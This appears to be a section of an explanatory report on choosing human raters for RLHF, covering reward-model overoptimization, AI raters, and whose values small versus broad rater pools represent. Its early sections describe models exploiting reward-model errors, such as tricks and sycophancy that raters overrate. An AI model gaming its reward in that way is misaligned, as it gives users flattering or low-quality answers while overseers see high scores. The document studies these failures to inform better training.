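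*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different way to stop a model from absorbing its raters' regular errors. During training, the model sees a description of whoever is judging it, including their weaknesses. After training, the developer replaces this with a description of an ideal judge. The model is meant to connect flattery, for example, with judges who like it, and drop it when the judge changes. The developer has to be able to describe the weakness, so the method suits known errors such as sycophancy better than errors nobody has noticed.

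### Why training finds the remaining errors

Even a reward model that is nearly always right can lead to a bad result, because training favours the outputs with the highest scores. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

The simplest form of training against a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose answers containing a certain trick score higher than any honest answer. The table shows how often the chosen answer contains the trick.

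| Answers drawn | Trick in 1 answer per 1,000 | Trick in 1 answer per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If better raters eliminate nine-tenths of the tricks that fool raters, a developer can search ten times as many answers before the problem is as bad as it was. This is a useful improvement, but stronger training cancels it out.

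The table also suggests that a small group should focus on labelling the highest-scoring outputs. A rater who looks at ordinary answers will see the rarer trick in the table once in 10,000 answers. If she looks at the highest-scoring answer from each batch of 10,000, she will see it in most of them. A few labels on these answers can therefore reveal a flaw that a large random sample would miss, provided that she recognises the trick. If it fools her too, her labels will confirm the reward model's mistake.

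Ordinary random error does less harm. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus an independent error, both following a bell curve. The expected gain in quality is then

$$\text{gain in quality} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any improvement in the score is real, so more selection always helps. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the errors have a distribution with a different shape, such as one where a few outputs are hugely overrated.

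Quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The large reward model that supplied the labels also served as the measure of true quality, so the researchers could train against a smaller reward model and watch what happened to the real score. They measured how far training had moved the language model with the KL divergence, which is zero when its probabilities for different answers haven't changed and grows as they do. Writing $d$ for the square root of this divergence, they found that true quality followed

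$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ largely sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce the gain. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone by twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-$n$ formula from selections among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

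Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. If more data halved $\beta$ and left $\alpha$ unchanged, the best-of-$n$ peak would be twice as high and twice as far out. But Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how the two constants depend on the amount of data. A penalty on moving too far from the starting model, a standard part of RLHF, didn't raise the peak and had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

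The large reward model that stood in for human raters in the experiment was, in effect, a perfect rater, because its scores were consistent and defined true quality. The decline came entirely from the smaller model's imperfect copy of those scores. A developer who found flawless raters would therefore still face this decline, and with a small group it would start sooner because the dataset would be smaller. If the raters also make mistakes, the measured curve shows only how well training satisfies them, and true quality could peak even earlier.

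The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons. The results, judged by GPT-4's preferences, followed the same formula as those from reinforcement learning. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length.

Aouad and colleagues supply the link to data size that Gao and colleagues couldn't find, at least in a simplified theory. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data provide no information about the quality of any others. So the model can't expect to do better than choosing the best of those $2M$. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, that best answer lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the average. A separate argument shows that moving the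 model by a KL divergence of $K$ can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller of the two limits applies, which gives

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min(K, \log 2M)}$$

(The full version also allows for the fact that only some of the labelled answers are relevant to a new prompt.)

Under the theory, a developer should stop when $K$ is about as large as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, this rule means that a developer with 10,000 comparisons should stop 3.4 units of KL divergence sooner than one with 300,000. In best-of-$n$ selection, $K$ is roughly $\log n - 1$, so the developer with a thirtieth as many comparisons should search through about a thirtieth as many answers.

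This rule applies to raters who are perfect or make random mistakes. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model as the source of truth, as Gao and colleagues did, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model by reinforcement learning. They left tests with human preferences to future work. If raters share an error, extra comparisons don't remove it, and the rule could permit too much training.

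### AI raters in place of people

If a small, trusted group can't provide enough feedback, a developer can train an AI model to imitate their ratings. One researcher who works on learning from human feedback suggested this in an early online discussion of Yudkowsky's list, arguing that relying on trusted experts alone would be too expensive, but that the model could supply as much feedback as training needs.

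Alternatively, the developer can write down principles for an AI rater to apply. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known method of this kind. Burns and colleagues note that it still begins with RLHF, so raters' mistakes can enter the model before the AI rater applies the principles. Written principles also capture only what people can put into words, and the experts whom Lin and colleagues studied had trouble describing the standards behind their scores.

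Xu and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well an AI rater does with only written instructions. GPT-4o received short definitions of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its labels led to an accuracy of about 75% on HH-RLHF. In a version that began with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini, five rounds of retraining without people left accuracy at 75.7%, while five rounds with human labels raised it to 87.7%. On summaries, the AI labels were nearly as good for training as the human ones. These tests used a 2024 model and the altered labels, so a current model might do considerably better, but they suggest that an AI rater can't reliably find its own errors by repetition.

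An AI rater that imitates a trusted group can inherit the group's errors and add its own. Suppose the group is right 95% of the time and the AI rater agrees with it 95% of the time. If the AI rater disagrees with the group only where the group is wrong, it is right every time. If it disagrees only where the group is right, it is right 90% of the time. Measuring agreement with the group can't distinguish these cases. Agreement tests for choosing people have the same weakness.

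The errors an AI rater adds are likely to be systematic, because it applies the same biases to every comparison. Collecting more labels from it won't remove them, and using several AI raters may help little, because the errors of the nine AI judges described earlier were so correlated. When an AI judge vetoed harmful conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot learned from the ones the judge let through.

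Training also changes which outputs the AI rater has to judge. A trusted group might check the AI rater's ratings of a thousand ordinary outputs and find almost no mistakes, but the model will then move towards the outputs that the AI rater overrates. The group would have to keep checking the highest-scoring outputs during training, while its members can still see what is wrong with them.

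## Whose values a small group leaves out

Raters chosen for their skill at catching errors also have their own tastes and politics, and the reward model learns those too. Their skill is a reason to trust them about false claims, but it gives them no special right to decide whether a chatbot may repeat the swear words in a song or how it should talk about abortion.

In the earlier decomposition, selecting raters adds the group's own deviation, $\bar{d}_S$, to the pool's average judgement. This helps when the deviation cancels the pool's average error. But suppose the question is how offensive a country's people find a joke. True quality $q$ is then the public's average rating, say 6 out of 10, which a large representative pool already gets right. If five excellent fact-checkers give the joke a 3, selecting them creates an error of 3 points.

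### Three roles for raters

Whether a small group is enough depends on what its judgements are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority as representatives of the public, in which case their verdict counts because of who they are, even if nobody can show it is correct.

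| Role | Whom to choose | How to treat dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | As a slip that the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | As a sign that somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the answer, so keep the percentages |
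| Authority | A random, representative sample | As a legitimate vote, to settle by a fair rule |

OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters for agreement with its researchers, which fits the first role. Coyne thinks that in the project behind HH-RLHF, Anthropic treated its crowd workers more as a source of evidence, because it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement.

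Authority is the least familiar role. Coyne accepts that a lone crowd worker has none, but argues that a representative group could acquire some if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions, much as a government sets up independent agencies to supervise the government itself. One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, but this method still leaves the developer with much of the power, because the developer chooses which groups of raters decide a question and in what proportions.

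Some roles for raters are incompatible. A developer can't treat raters as the public's representatives and also dismiss those who disagree with the company. Vague instructions cause a milder version of this problem. A rater told to make outputs "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, her own view or her neighbours'. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters agree so little.

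### What changes when the pool changes

Many preference judgements come from a very small pool of people, sometimes the developer's own staff, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested how a small group's choice of model affects everyone else. Their 1,500 participants talked to 21 language models and scored the replies. The researchers then drew small groups from the US participants, found the model each group rated highest, and checked how much other people liked it.

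Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the population rated poorly. This is mostly due to chance, which would affect small groups even if nobody's values differed systematically. Who was in the group also mattered. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that the US sample as a whole liked less than those picked by mixed groups. Groups of 100 white people picked models that the population rated slightly higher on average but non-white participants rated lower.

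No choice of group would have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite among the four or so replies on the screen. Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, with little spread. They agreed much less about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and answers scattered across the scale.

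Kirk and colleagues compared finished models, and some of the differences may be noise, since PRISM's participants could be inconsistent even when rating identical replies. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.

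These results show that a group's leanings affect the model trained on its feedback, but not that women or liberals are better raters. GPT-4o-mini supplied the final scores, and its scoring may match these groups' idea of what is toxic or emotionally aware.

Ali and colleagues also found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating. They conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, so much of the benefit may come from recording how strongly people felt on average. Training only on replies that everyone rated the same did worst by far, but raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, so this method also had the least data.

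### Experts and the public on safety

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people in the US judge the safety of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 verdicts on every conversation. They compared the majority's verdict with a label from in-house safety experts, and the two conflicted on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all the conversations, only the experts called the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did.

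Whether the crowd missed about 105 unsafe conversations depends on whose standard applies. The experts belonged to the team that writes the rules for raters, and a rater had to answer 16 questions about each conversation. Some concerned facts, such as whether the chatbot had repeated a debunked theory. Others concerned bias against a group, or company policy on promoting brands and celebrities. A "yes" to any question made the whole conversation unsafe. The experts are the better guide to company policy, and perhaps to misinformation, but 104 varied people are better evidence of what the public finds unacceptable than a handful of staff.

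Even removing careless raters involved a judgement about values. One warning sign was giving every conversation the same label. This is a sensible way to catch people who click without reading, but it would also catch someone who believes words alone are never unsafe.

### Values that no answer on the screen expresses

A broad pool of raters can't express its values if the answers they choose between are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model produces only secular replies, the raters' choices can't reveal that difference.

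The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among AI-generated replies that the researchers had curated to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People varied widely within every country, so a single set of "Indian" or "American" values would misrepresent many of them. The range of values in 21 language models' English replies covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

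Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. By their count, the HH-RLHF dataset came from 115 raters. They also showed that models could learn a chosen set of values much better from varied replies, though in that test GPT-4o rather than people picked the preferred replies.

*PLURAL* (2026) covers more countries without asking anyone to rate replies. A program created its roughly 500,000 preference examples for 20 countries by turning answers to a long-running values survey into imagined choices between replies. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting models more representative of their national values. This is a cheap way to include people whom a developer would never hire, but we can't tell from someone's survey answers about religion or family how they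 want a chatbot to talk about those subjects.

### Why a rater's group predicts so little

Despite these findings, a few raters chosen from each demographic group may not represent the rest, because individual ratings are hard to predict from demographics. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added raters' demographic groups to a model that predicts who will find a text toxic, which didn't significantly improve its predictions. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result for gender, age, race and education, but found that a person's own earlier ratings helped considerably.

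Group membership can affect a pool's average even when it predicts little about each member. Suppose two equally large groups differ in average strictness by 0.3 standard deviations. Membership then explains about 2% of the variation between people, the same share that Li and colleagues found for raters' traits in PluriHarms. A random member of the stricter group is stricter than a random member of the other only 58% of the time. But if a developer averages 100 people from each group, the stricter group has the higher average 98% of the time. One woman or one conservative on a panel of five therefore represents women or conservatives poorly, but a pool made up mostly of one group can still shift the model.

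The makeup of a group of raters sometimes hardly matters. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), political, age and gender groups produced nearly the same overall ranking, though individuals often disagreed about single items. That ranking agreed only moderately with one based on logic. If persuasive but illogical arguments appeal to every group, a more diverse pool of raters will make the same error.

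### When the majority is wrong about a minority

A representative pool can also fail the people a remark targets. Suppose the targeted group makes up 10% of the pool, and 80% of its members find the remark offensive, compared with 20% of everyone else. Only 26% of the pool objects, so a majority vote would rate the remark acceptable. A panel of five drawn at random from the pool has no member of the group 59% of the time.

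Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model that predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it. It was 22% better than a baseline at predicting individual ratings. Unlike the two studies above, this one found demographic information useful, alongside people's opinions about online content. Questions about people's experiences online could replace much of the demographic information.

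The majority is wrong here only if the question is whether the remark offends its targets, since the majority is right by definition about what most people find offensive. Coyne makes the related point that people in a particular situation may foresee harms that outsiders miss. A developer looking for harms therefore needs a wide range of raters, with small groups making up a larger share of the raters than of the population.

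### The case for each kind of group

The best reason to keep the group narrow is accountability. If a company's own people set the standard, the company can't blame the public when its model causes harm. Coyne adds that developers have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, which gives them a strong claim to decide matters of style. A few people who discuss hard cases can also apply the same rule consistently, while a large pool might allow a joke about one religion and reject the same joke about another because different people rated them.

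A narrow group of experts will also make fewer factual mistakes, and popular preferences don't always serve people's interests. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can harm users.

Part of the case for a broad group is legitimacy. When a model influences how millions of people encounter a political dispute, those people have a claim to a say in how it behaves, however well informed the developer's staff are. Recruiting varied crowd workers only partly meets that claim. PRISM's participants, for example, all spoke English and worked through one online platform, and their fellow citizens did not choose them.

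Broad groups also know things that specialists don't. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt give two examples in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* Primate researchers overemphasised males' role in shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field. During the coronavirus pandemic, social scientists and retirement home managers exposed problems that medical experts had overlooked. In both cases, the newcomers corrected the experts about facts as well as values.

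They also argue that a lack of diversity plays a crucial role in sycophancy. This part of their argument is weaker, since a politically balanced pool of raters can still favour answers that agree with the user.

### Different raters for different questions

Coyne proposes splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. People with the relevant knowledge would judge facts such as a medicine's dose, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and representatives with real authority would judge political controversies. The designers could keep control of style.

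Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. Physicians rate each answer's accuracy, and a broad sample of the public rates its tone. Coyne would let the designers decide the tone, but if they want the tone patients prefer, they need evidence from people like those patients. Physicians may be poor judges of what patients prefer. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, people seeking support often agreed more closely with the crowd than with the experts when rating supportive messages.

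| Answer | Accuracy (physicians) | Tone (public) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, curt | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong dose, kind | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

With equal weights, the answer with the wrong dose gets the higher total score. The answer with the right dose wins only if accuracy counts for more than 6/11 of the total, or about 55%. A safer rule is to discard any answer that physicians score below 7 and let the public's ratings choose among the rest, so that kindness can't make up for a dangerous mistake. If the model can write an answer that is both correct and kind, that answer wins under either rule.

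Ali and colleagues' results offer some support for treating dimensions separately. Training on one group's ratings of either toxicity or emotional awareness had no significant effect on the other. But training on both reduced toxicity by about a third less than training on toxicity ratings alone, so good labels for each dimension don't guarantee a model that does well on all of them.

People also find it hard to judge one quality of an answer separately from another. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, participants missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. Physicians might also miss more errors in assertive answers, so a developer could show them the answer's medical claims in plain wording.

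### Where facts and values can't be separated

Harm is the hardest dimension to assign. Suppose a physician is 90% sure that a suggested dose is safe for a patient. Whether she should approve the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If approving an unsafe dose is $c$ times as bad as rejecting a safe one, she should approve only when her confidence exceeds

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

She approves at $c = 5$, where the threshold is 83%, but rejects at $c = 20$, where it is 95%. Two physicians who agree completely about the evidence can therefore give opposite labels. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, and González Barman and colleagues use it to argue that nobody can keep values entirely out of factual judgements.

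A developer could reduce the problem by asking physicians for probabilities and the public for the threshold. But someone first has to decide which outcomes count as harm. A physician may consider drowsiness a minor side effect, while a lorry driver knows he could lose his job because of it. Physicians need that knowledge to assess the facts, so they can't complete even their part alone.

Who gets the final say on a question can depend largely on whether it is classified as political or factual. Coyne asks whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, and assigns that choice to representatives even though the question has a factual answer. On this view, the public could vote to stop a model from stating a fact that experts have confirmed.

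Somebody also has to decide how much weight each dimension gets. Coyne leaves this unresolved and suggests asking again whether designers, evidence or representatives should decide. In practice, a developer that never asks will set the weights itself. It could then advertise that physicians and the public had shaped its model while keeping the most important decisions for itself, which Coyne compares to laundering responsibility.
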